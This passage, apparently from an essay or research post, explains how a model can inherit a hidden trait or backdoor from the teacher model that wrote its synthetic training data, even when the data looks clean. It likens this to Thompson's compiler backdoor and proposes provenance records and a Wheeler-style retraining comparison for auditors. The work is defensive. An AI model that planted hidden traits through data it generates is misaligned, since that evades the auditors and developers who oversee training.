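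A model can inherit a hidden trait from the teacher model that wrote its training data, even if a reviewer finds nothing wrong with the data and an independent rerun reproduces the checkpoint exactly. Ken Thompson's compiler posed a similar problem, because it could insert a backdoor into a new compiler built from clean source code. Training records should therefore identify the model that wrote each synthetic example, and auditors should examine that model too. This matters most when a developer uses a model to write training data for another version of the same model.

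An auditor could also adapt Wheeler's test by having a trusted, unrelated model write new answers to the same prompts, then repeating the fine-tuning from a trusted parent. The new answers would produce different weights, so the auditor could not check for an exact match. But the auditor could use the retrained model as a clean reference and investigate behaviors that appeared only in the original checkpoint. Some of these differences would not be signs of sabotage, because two unsabotaged teacher models would also write different answers.
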